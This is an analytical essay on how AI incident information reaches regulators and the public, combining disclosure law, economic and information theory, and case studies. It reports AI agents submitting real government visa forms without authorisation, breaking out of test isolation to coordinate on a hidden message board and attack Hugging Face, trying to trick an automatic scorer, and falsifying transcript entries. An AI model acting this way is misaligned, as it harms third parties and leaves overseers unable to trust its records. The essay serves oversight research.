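# How single-channel reporting distorts what overseers learn about AI system behaviour, and how to verify it

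## How information about an AI system reaches its overseers

In single-channel reporting, everything an overseer learns about an AI system's behaviour passes through one intermediary or one internal pipeline. An overseer is anyone outside the team that runs the system who has a duty or a claim to judge it, such as a regulator, a board, a government testing institute or the public. The developer is the company that builds an AI model and runs it internally or sells access to it. A channel is a route by which information about the system's behaviour reaches an overseer, and an intermediary is the person, team, company or other AI model that selects, summarises or passes on information along that route.

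Most of what outsiders know about advanced AI comes through the developer, because the developer owns the machines the system runs on and so holds the records. This matters more now that models work as agents, opening web pages and filling in forms without a person watching each step.

Single-channel reporting can distort an overseer's picture of an AI system even when every sentence in the reports is true. The people who write a report choose which cases to include and how to describe their severity, and they cannot include cases they never found. This differs from secrecy, where the developer passes nothing on, and from lying, where it passes on something false. A useful test is whether the overseer could learn of a case some other way if the developer left it out. If not, the overseer has only one channel, however many documents it receives and however candid the developer is.

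### The overseers and their documents

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release under an executive order that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as voluntary. The White House also has a task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The European Union has its AI Office, Britain has its AI Security Institute, and several American states have begun giving their own agencies a role. Outside government there are evaluation groups such as METR, along with academics, journalists and everyone who uses or is affected by the systems.

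These overseers mostly read four kinds of document.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report the model's test results and known risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for two of its Claude models covered safety tests before release, tests of how the models handle forbidden requests, and, for the first time, a detailed assessment of whether the models had harmful tendencies of their own. Anthropic picked the tests, ran most of them and wrote up the results. A developer can revise its card after publication.

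Risk reports are closer to legal briefs because they argue for a conclusion. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic set out to argue that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded some lesser faults, such as flattering users and writing code merely to pass a test. This was a reasonable way to keep the argument manageable, but the company making the argument also decided what it would cover. Anthropic now issues such reports every three to six months.

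An incident notice covers a single incident, meaning an event in which an AI system acted against the intentions of its developer or user, or caused harm. The developer normally writes the notice and chooses when to send it and to whom. After one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month from discovery before emailing a general public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

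Of the four, only outside evaluations are written by someone other than the developer, who usually still controls what the evaluator can access. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and each had to relax some of its safety filters so that the other's tests could run. Anthropic reached OpenAI's models through the API and left out o3-pro, a flagship reasoning model, because the API for that model did not suit its tools. Sometimes the outsider's record is independent of the developer's. Britain's institute, for example, published an account of unsanctioned behaviour that it saw in its own tests of an Anthropic model.

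An entry in a public register of AI incidents may repeat a developer's account rather than provide an independent one. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register, covers break-ins by Claude models during security tests. Its summary is labelled "AI generated", and the break-ins became public through Anthropic's own announcement. Finding the same facts in the entry and the announcement therefore doesn't independently confirm them.

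### From the action to the overseer's desk

Information about a system's behaviour passes through seven stages.

1. The system acts.
2. A computer records the act. For an agent the usual record is a transcript, which stores one run with its actions and often its written reasoning.
3. Someone or something notices it. This may be an employee, or a monitor, which is software (often itself an AI model) that scans activity and raises alerts.
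4. Staff judge whether it is worth escalating to people with authority.
5. A person or an AI model summarises it for readers who will never open the transcript.
6. The company decides what to disclose, to whom, and when.
7. The overseer reads what arrives.

Each stage receives only what the previous stage let through, so if nobody notices a case at stage three, honesty at stage six cannot recover it.

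Information about one event from 2026 reached overseers. On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described several kinds of behaviour that the company had not intended, including one that concerned visa forms.

Anthropic asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in some runs the model had closed the practice copy by accident. The model filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August.

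Anthropic had the transcripts and the State Department had received the forms, but the department seems to have learned what the forms were only when Anthropic contacted it.

Anthropic began a review of old transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The review started with those tests because models might have broken into real systems during them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the review later expanded to scan roughly 481 million transcripts. The first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic widened the search only afterwards to include milder cases, in which a model had touched a real website in some unintended way. In late September, it found the incidents that it reported in October, so the May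 application had gone unnoticed for about four months. The other 19 applications were submitted after the review had started, during types of tests it had not yet reached.

**Escalation.** How staff argued over the visa forms is not public, but the order of the search is. Anthropic looked first for anything as severe as the summer's break-ins, found nothing more, and then looked for less severe events. In a search of that kind, staff rank events by how serious they expect each type to be, before anyone has read the transcript.

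In its published report, Anthropic summarised the behaviour in four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* relays the public version of the practice-form case, in which the model went to the actual government website and submitted the real form "several times in the same evaluation". That is true, but "several" is a mild word for what may have been as many as 20 submissions.

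Anthropic disclosed different details to different audiences. On Thursday, October 8, it told the State Department how many applications there had been and in which months. It also briefed the White House. In its public report a day later, Anthropic said it had left out the agencies' names and some detail about each case because including them might expose weaknesses in the agencies' systems and because the organisations had asked it to. These are good reasons, but the omissions still limit what an outside reader can learn. The public learned of the 20 visa applications from *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), which reported a State Department official's description of them. The link between those applications and the unnamed agency's form in the public report is an inference, though a very natural one, that Hoefer and others drew by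 comparing the two accounts.

Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact". The task force, relying on what Anthropic had told it, wrote of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The State Department official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems. None of these descriptions is false, but each would give someone who read only that one a rather different idea of what happened. Reports can also contain plain errors. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 applications to August 2025, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives August 2026, which fits the other accounts.

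The State Department could see for itself that it had processed nothing, so on that fact the public had a second channel besides the company. The official who gave the count of 20 was relaying what Anthropic had reported. In the account that Curi and colleagues give, the official did not say whether the department had counted the forms itself, so Anthropic may have been the only source for that number.

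### Reporting duties in December 2026

Fischer and Presta point out that no American federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its model has escaped human control. Instead, there is a patchwork of state laws, one European law and a White House demand.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | The developer's, though the public may also report |
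| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | New York State | The developer's |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | "Serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The developer's, though the AI Office can ask for more |
| Super Intelligence Force statement, October 2026 | Any incident involving a company's models | "Immediately" | Federal officials, the entities affected and the public | The developer's |

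Much of the filtering comes from the rules on which events must be reported. California's definition mostly covers events that kill or injure someone, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Fischer and Presta found that no escape by an AI agent so far had clearly met that definition. An Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, with a 72-hour limit and much the same definition.

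The European reporting trigger is wider but unclear. It covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI notified the AI Office. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident, even though it remains unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report it. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding.

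The White House demand is the broadest and has the least legal and administrative backing. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising layers of internal controls and audits. The demand to report came ten days later, prompted by the visa case, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In its statement, the task force called notification "not optional", but it cited its memorandum of understanding with the companies rather than a statute, and it named no penalty for failing to report. The reporting process is still being designed. The task force began work in mid-October on what *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described as a 120-day timetable, and it assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a way for companies to flag incidents.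 *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent and so a weak source, reports that the task force is also urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents.

The most exact federal wording so far is in voluntary guidance from October, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly defined a "control incident". As Hoefer explains it, this is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. The definition covers events that affect nobody outside the company, but not those in which an attacker steered the agent. The agencies also defined a control near-miss, which falls short of an incident but creates a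 foreseeable risk of one. They opened channels for reporting both and asked developers to keep tamper-resistant logs. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and that seems right.

The incidents appear minor under the binding laws, since they injured nobody and damaged no property, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. Anthropic told the State Department about them although no statute clearly required it to. A less forthcoming company could have kept quiet at small legal risk.

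If the statutes had covered the case, however, California's 15-day limit would have run from the date the developer discovered the incident. Anthropic made its discoveries in late September and contacted the department on October 8, so it would have met that limit or come close, but it would have missed a 72-hour limit counted from the same moment. Neither limit would have included the previous four months, when the May application sat unread in a transcript.

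## Why a single source misleads even a careful overseer

Every stage between an AI system and its overseer can lose cases, as the unread visa application showed, and the losses multiply.

Suppose a developer's systems cause 100 incidents in a year. (The incident figures in this and later examples are invented.) Its computers record 95% of the incidents, staff or monitors notice half of those recorded, staff escalate 60% of those noticed, and the company discloses 40% of those escalated. The overseer then hears of about 11 of the 100 incidents (0.95 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.114).

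| Stage | Share passed on | Incidents left | What the overseer would see if this stage alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 95% | 95 | 12 |
| Noticing | 50% | 47.5 | 23 |
| Escalation | 60% | 28.5 | 19 |
| Disclosure | 40% | 11.4 | 28.5 |

Even if this developer disclosed every incident that its staff escalated, the overseer would still miss more than 70 of the 100, though none of these rates looks scandalous alone. A law that punishes non-disclosure affects only the last rate, the share of escalated incidents that the developer discloses. Each extra stage loses more reports, even when every stage works well. If five stages each pass on 90% of the reports they receive, only 59% get through, and every layer of management that a report must pass through adds another stage.

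### Ten reports could mean 12 incidents or 100

An overseer doesn't see the table. It sees a number of reports, R, which equals the number of incidents, N, times the reporting rate, r (the share of real incidents that reach the overseer):

R = N × r

Suppose ten reports arrive in a year. There may have been 12 incidents with a reporting rate of 83%, or 100 incidents with a reporting rate of 10%. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even unlimited data from this channel could not settle which is true. Ten more years of reports would let the overseer estimate N × r, the number of incidents times the reporting rate, more precisely, but would leave each factor as uncertain as before.

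An overseer can't use the month-to-month variation in reports to tell how many incidents go unreported, either. If incidents happen at random, at an average of λ a month, and each has the same chance r of being reported, then the reports also arrive at random, at an average of λr a month. Their pattern depends only on the product λr, so it can't be used to estimate λ or r separately.

Trends in reported incidents are ambiguous in the same way. If a developer installs a better monitor and reports 20% of incidents instead of 10%, its reports double even though its systems behave as before. A rival that stops looking for incidents will seem to improve. An overseer that ranks developers by reported incidents therefore risks penalising the one that searches hardest.

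If the ten reports are true and describe different events, there were at least ten incidents. An overseer confident that between 20% and 50% of incidents are reported can also conclude that there were between 20 and 50. But it needs evidence other than the reports to support that range of reporting rates, such as a comparison of two records kept by different people.

So far every incident has had the same chance of being reported, but in practice the chances differ. Say there are 90 mild incidents and 10 severe ones, and the channel passes on 20% of the mild ones and 5% of the severe ones, perhaps because the severe ones go to lawyers first. On average, the overseer will receive 18 mild reports and 0.5 severe ones. Severe cases then make up 10% of incidents but about 3% of reports. This distortion is called selection, and it occurs when the cases passed on differ systematically from those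 held back.

The ratio between the two reporting rates determines how far the mix of reports departs from the true mix of incidents. The true odds of severe to mild are 1 to 9, but severe incidents are reported a quarter as often, so the odds among the reports are 1 to 36. Collecting ten times as many reports at the same rates would leave the odds at 1 to 36 and make the overseer more confident in a wrong figure. With only ten severe incidents, the overseer also has a 60% chance of seeing none of them.

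Selection can also favour severe incidents. Reporting laws mostly cover grave events, and Anthropic searched its old transcripts for the gravest ones first. If half of the severe incidents were reported but only 5% of the mild ones, the overseer would receive, on average, five severe reports and four or five mild ones, and might conclude that most incidents are severe. The overseer cannot tell from the reports alone whether they over-represent severe incidents or mild ones.

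### What silence is worth

Often no report arrives, and the overseer has to decide how reassured to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. Let p be the probability of a serious problem before anyone hears anything, and m the chance that the channel misses a serious problem if there is one. If the channel never raises false alarms, then after silence the probability is

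p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a serious problem, and the reporting channel misses 70% of such problems. The overseer hears about six of the 20 and hears nothing about the other 14 or the 80 developers with no problem. Of these 94 silent developers, 14 have a serious problem, so a developer's silence lowers the overseer's estimate that it has one only from 20% to about 15%. If the channel missed only 5% of problems, one of 81 silent developers would have a serious problem, and the estimate would fall to about 1%.

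Depending on m, a statement that there were no serious incidents can be strong evidence or almost none. In the stage-loss example, a problem that causes only one incident has an 89% chance of getting lost, so a report of no incidents lowers a 20% suspicion only to 18%.

Repeated silence is stronger evidence than a single silent report if each report has a fresh chance of revealing the problem. If four quarterly reports each miss 70% of problems independently, all four together would miss 24%, and four silences would lower the probability of a problem from 20% to about 6%. But a monitor that cannot recognise some kind of behaviour in January usually cannot recognise it in April. If the same blind spot causes every miss, the later silent reports add nothing to the first, and the overseer's estimate should still be 15%. It is easy to mistake the four reports for independent evidence because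 they arrive as separate documents.

### Why silence ought to be bad news

These calculations treat the channel as passively losing information, but a developer chooses what to say and knows that the overseer is listening. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theoretical work into two approaches. In one, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can check what it says. In the other, first developed by Crawford and Sobel and by Green and Stokey, the sender can also lie, because others cannot check its claims.

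The first approach begins with a hopeful argument, usually called unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or make a claim such as "at least six", but he may not say anything false. If he says "at least six", buyers infer that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they infer that the box is empty. A seller who expects this reasoning does best to state the true number.

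The same reasoning applies to incidents. Suppose ten developers each had a different number of serious incidents last year, from zero to nine, and each can prove its number. If all keep quiet, the overseer assumes the average, 4.5, for each of them. The developers with four or fewer would look better by proving their numbers, so they do. The average among the remaining five is seven, so the developers with five and six now have a reason to disclose. That raises the average to eight, so the developer with seven discloses, and then the one with eight. Only the developer with nine has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the overseer can infer its number from its silence.

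This result does not require competition. Grossman proved it for a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with him before and never will again, which is where the temptation to mislead is greatest. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for what he called persuasion games, such as a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. In his proof, a seller can always disclose everything, so no seller accepts a worse outcome than full disclosure would bring. Buyers who understand sellers' motives do not overrate the product on average, so sellers as a group do no better than under full disclosure. Each seller must therefore get exactly what full disclosure would bring. In equilibrium the buyer shows "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst about whatever the seller withholds.

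Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts, like anyone overseeing a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts. In that case, the seller reports as many of the most favourable facts as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. If an overseer has time for only five of 50 test results and the company chooses which five, the overseer should assume that the other 45 are no better than the weakest of the five.

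If all this held for AI incidents, reporting duties would be largely pointless. Grossman distinguished laws that require sellers to disclose from laws that forbid them to lie, and his argument implies that a ban on lying is enough where buyers can check claims without effort or expense. In that case, California could ban false statements and wait for developers to disclose incidents voluntarily.

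### Why it often isn't

The argument requires that the sender cannot lie, that checking takes no resources, and that the overseer knows the sender has the information. Milgrom acknowledged that his version rests on a strong assumption, because the buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

That assumption is especially problematic for incidents. A seller with good apples can open the box, but a developer with a good record has to prove that something did not happen, and handing over two incident reports does not prove that there was no third. The developers with the best records, whose disclosures would start the unravelling, therefore have the least evidence to show.

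The other weak point is the assumption that the sender is known to have information. Milgrom suggested a model in which sellers differ in how much they know and buyers cannot check, but he did not develop it. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why company managers withhold information whose release would change the share price without harming the business. One of its two explanations is that shareholders cannot tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, since their silence could also mean they have no news.

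A small example shows how much developers can hide by keeping quiet. Suppose each developer's systems have a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. Three-quarters of developers have searched their records and know their score. The other quarter have not searched, so they have no score to report. Developers that know their score can prove it or keep quiet, and they want the overseer to think well of them.

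In equilibrium, every developer that knows its score is below 33 keeps quiet. The silent group then consists of the developers that never looked, whose scores average 50, and an equally large group hiding scores that average about 17. Together they average 33, so the overseer treats a silent developer as a 33. A developer scoring 40 therefore reports its score, while one scoring 5 stays silent and is treated as a 33. In general, if a fraction q of developers have not looked, those that know their score hide it when it is below 100 × √q / (1 + √q). Because of the square root, this threshold falls slowly as q shrinks. When only 4% of developers have not looked, about the lowest-scoring sixth of the informed ones can still hide.

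The overseer makes no mistake in this example. Its estimate of silent developers is right on average but badly wrong about many of them, and being more suspicious of them all would be unfair to those that had nothing to say. For example, an overseer would have been mistaken to treat Anthropic's silence about the visa forms in August 2026 as concealment.

An overseer therefore benefits from knowing how a developer searched, as well as what it found. If the overseer can confirm that the developer scanned a given set of transcripts for a given kind of behaviour, it can rule out the innocent explanation that the developer never looked, and silence about that behaviour becomes suspicious again. A developer that wants to preserve that excuse has a reason to keep its searches vague, or not to search.

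Real people also seem less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a disclosure game. A sender saw a whole number from one to five and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were more accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were higher. By the unravelling argument, senders with any number above one should show it, and receivers should treat silence as a one.

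Senders showed their good numbers and withheld their bad ones. How much they withheld correlated closely with what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender withheld a number. For example, if senders hide only ones and twos, and hide them equally often, a hidden number averages 1.5. A receiver who guesses 2.5 is then one point too generous on average, and a sender who withholds a one gets a guess 1.5 points above the true number.

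Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. That probably makes the result more worrying for oversight, because a player in a laboratory can learn after each round what the silent sender withheld, while a regulator normally learns what a silent developer withheld only if somebody else finds out. Still, a guessing game between volunteers differs from the work of a regulator with lawyers and a budget, so the experiment is better evidence that the mistake comes naturally than of how often regulators make it.

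### When nobody can check the words

Much of what developers tell overseers is a matter of judgement. Grossman contrasted a doctor who states how many malpractice suits he faces, which anyone can check, with one who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Anthropic's verdict on its October cases, "minimal real-world impact", falls between the two. An outsider with access could check parts of it, but Anthropic decides how much harm counts as minimal.

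*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows that when a better-informed sender can say anything and has somewhat different interests from the receiver, the sender can credibly convey only a range in which the truth lies. The closer the two sides' interests, the finer the ranges can be. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

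In the standard worked example, the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver to act as if it were 1/20 higher than it is. A developer's natural bias is downward. Suppose, then, that an incident's severity is scored from 0 to 100, and that the overseer wants its response to match the severity while the developer wants a response five points milder. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants.

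Even a five-point bias is enough to rule out exact reports. If the overseer took reports at face value, a developer with an incident of severity 60 would report 55. The overseer would expect this and add five to every report. The developer would then report 50, and the two would keep adjusting without ever reaching a stable report.

Reporting by range can be stable, because a developer that wants to understate severity has to report an entirely different range. With a five-point bias, the finest workable set has three ranges: low (0 to 53), middle (53 to 87) and high (87 to 100). The overseer responds to each report with the midpoint of its range. In the earlier example of an incident of severity 60, the developer would like a response of 55. Reporting "middle" leads to a response of 70, which is 15 points too harsh for the developer, and reporting "low" leads to a response of about 27, which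 is 28 points too mild. The developer therefore truthfully reports "middle", because that response is closer to the one it wants.

At most three ranges fit on the scale. Each range must be wider than the next more severe one by four times the bias, here 20 points, to keep a developer at a boundary from understating severity. Even if the narrowest range had no width, four ranges would need 0 + 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 points, and the scale has only 100. With a bias of 25 points or more, not even two ranges fit, and the overseer learns nothing from what the developer says.

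The three ranges differ in width. If the developer admits that an incident was severe, the overseer can place its severity within a 13-point range, since nobody with this bias would admit that falsely. An assurance that it was minor leaves a range covering more than half the scale. The resulting error is also larger than the bias that causes it. An overseer using these ranges is typically off by about 13 points (root-mean-square error), compared with 29 with no report. Three ranges is the best case. The same theory also allows outcomes with two ranges or only one, and with one, the overseer ignores every report, so the developer has no reason to make reports informative.

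Real developers are not entirely free to say what they like, because a false statement can lead to lawsuits or lost customers. This makes them somewhat like Grossman's seller, who cannot lie. The theory fits best when a developer calls something "minor" or "limited" and outsiders cannot measure it.

### Why better analysis cannot repair the channel

The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, limits how far an overseer can make up for a poor channel by applying statistics or having a very capable AI model read the reports.

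Let X be what the AI system did, Y what the channel delivered, and Z anything that the overseer works out from Y. The theorem uses a quantity called mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average, in bits. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In words, no processing of the reports can yield more information about the system's behaviour than the reports already contained. The proof takes two lines. The information that Y and Z together give about X can be split in two ways:

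I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already has Y, which is zero because Z came from Y. The term I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

In the example of the silent developers, an overseer who gives a 20% probability to a serious problem has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether there is one. The channel that misses 70% of problems removes an average of 0.15 bits of that uncertainty, and the channel that misses 5% removes 0.64. No analysis of the first channel's output can remove more than 0.15 bits on average.

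The inequality also applies to every stage in a chain, so the overseer can receive no more information than got through the worst stage. This limit holds whatever caused the loss, whether a logging server crashed or an executive tactfully left something out. *Strategic Compression and Transmission of Information* (2015) combines the two theories by treating Crawford and Sobel's sender and receiver as an encoder and a decoder with different objectives, whereas in ordinary communication engineering both have the same objective.

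Analysis is still useful, because most readers extract far less from a 200-page system card than it contains, and a good analyst, human or AI, can close that gap. An overseer may also notice that a table has lost a row since the last edition, which is information the reports already contained. But the theorem means that no analysis can recover a case that left no trace in the reports the overseer received. To learn about such a case, the overseer needs evidence that depends on the system's behaviour by another route, such as a victim's server logs or the developer's answer to a mandatory question. Z then no longer depends on Y alone, so the limit no longer applies.

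### What a second sender adds

Adding a second source that misses just as many problems helps a little. If two channels each miss 70% of serious problems, and do so independently, hearing nothing from either lowers a 20% suspicion to about 11%, compared with 15% for one channel. A second source with a motive to expose what the first one hides can help much more, because it makes withholding detectable, which Milgrom's argument requires.

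When nobody can verify the reports, the benefit of consulting a second source depends on how the sources' interests align. Krishna and Morgan, in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), studied a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn about one question, such as the severity of an incident. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed. Even then, one round of advice does not reveal the whole truth, though letting the experts rebut each other can. A developer and a contractor who depends on it for work are close to the first case, while a developer and a company that its AI agent hacked look more like the second.

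Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that with two or more senders, full revelation becomes possible in nearly all cases when the question has several dimensions, even if the senders' interests are very far from the receiver's. The receiver relies on each sender only for the part of the question on which that sender has no reason to mislead.

Suppose an agent has broken into a hospital's records, and a regulator wants to know how recklessly the agent behaved and how weak the hospital's defences were. The developer would like the agent to seem less reckless, but only wants the defences judged correctly. The hospital would like its defences to seem stronger, but only wants the agent's behaviour judged correctly. The regulator should therefore ask the hospital about the agent and the developer about the defences, so that each answers the question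 it wants judged correctly.

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, ran a laboratory version using a question with two dimensions and two possible values on each. Receivers learned more from two senders than from one, and how much they learned depended partly on whether a sender's interests matched the receiver's on a given dimension. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, got a less encouraging result. Full revelation is theoretically achievable in their set-up, but participants reached it only in particular settings. Senders usually conveyed only partial information and tended to exaggerate.

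The hospital example also shows how much the theory assumes. A working-paper version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* gives a sufficient condition: the senders report simultaneously, everyone's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from what they want, and the senders' preferred outcomes do not lie along one line through the receiver's. A hospital that feared for its reputation might want to play down the whole affair, including any recklessness. If the developer wanted to skew the overseer's view in exactly the same direction, the two could not keep each other honest on any part of the question. The senders must also not agree on a story beforehand, which is hard to expect of a developer and a customer who have a contract with each other.

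The basic version of the theory also assumes that each sender knows the whole truth. But a developer may know little about a hospital's defences, and the hospital may not know that the intruder was an AI agent. Similarly, the State Department apparently held the visa forms without knowing that a model had filed them.

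## What records, monitors and AI-written summaries leave out

More than half of the incidents in the earlier invented example were lost before anyone had to decide whether to report them, because no computer recorded them or nobody noticed them. A developer may be willing to disclose such incidents, but it doesn't know about them.

The best-documented real example is OpenAI's incident of July 2026, because the victim, the developer and an outside evaluator all published accounts of it. OpenAI was testing agents with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to break into software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they found a way to leave each other messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of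 them went on to attack the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR concluded that most of the attackers were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, ran about 5%.

### Gaps in the transcripts

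METR had a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. It also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, but it estimated that it had only a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent had done. The agents' computers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which wiped the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of that period. Anything the agent had posted to the message board survived. One agent later came across messages it had written before a reset and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Other transcripts stopped too early. METR found a message that an agent had apparently posted two hours after its transcript ended.

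The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. METR looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, it hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and predicted it from the neighbouring ones. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test is also weak evidence of the method's accuracy for stretches in which an agent rarely saw the time.

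Agents had other places to communicate, including outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages agents passed through the same server. METR thought this was about right but did not check it carefully.

### Falsified entries

Those gaps were mostly accidents, but agents also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR reviewed. Every case METR found was a small, easily recognised test of whether falsification would work. The agents wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts, and their reasoning about tampering was always about fooling the scorer, never people. Some also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries, but METR found no case in which this worked.

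METR could easily have missed all of this. On the first of its three visits to OpenAI, it had AI models search 10 to 30 transcripts for deception. If 7% of transcripts contain falsified entries, a random sample of ten has a 48% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 30 has an 11% chance. METR's sample was not fully random, so these figures are only a rough guide. On the second visit, it searched all of the roughly 285 transcripts it then had, but it looked for attempts to deceive humans, and these agents were trying to deceive a program. On the third visit, while following up an earlier search, METR came across some falsified entries and wrote a new search for tampering, which led to the 96 cases. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, its report would probably not have mentioned them.

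The true number is probably higher than 96, because the search missed some cases that METR knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. If the search caught four in five cases, for example, the true number would be 120 altered transcripts, or about 9%. METR's estimate of how many agents were interested in tampering depends even more on the search. A narrow definition gave at least 20% of agents, and an earlier, looser one gave about 50%.

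A good enough falsification would leave no trace in the transcript. METR argues against this possibility on the grounds that perfect concealment is far beyond crude tests, so if any agent had achieved it, there should also be cases of intermediate quality, and METR found none. The argument is sensible, but it relies on a search that had already missed cases much easier to spot.

In a technical report published the same day as METR's, OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. METR says that agents did alter the transcripts it received. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI had not observed the cases METR found. Neither report settles the question, which matters because a monitor reading a falsified log would be checking events that never happened.

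Investigators could compare what an agent appeared to have done with its written reasoning, because the agents did not disguise that reasoning. METR searched for agents planning to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, and OpenAI described the models as highly explicit about their attempts at deception. METR suggested that agents may have left their reasoning undisguised because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, this check depends on a training practice that a developer could change.

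### How long it took OpenAI to notice

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in earlier runs leave each other messages on a shared server and reach the internet. An internal OpenAI team sees examples of both. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and its message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
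| July 5 | Another alert follows a crash of the server. Responders find signs of a break-in at administrator level and take the server offline. |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the attack affected its data. |
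| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity starts OpenAI's response. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

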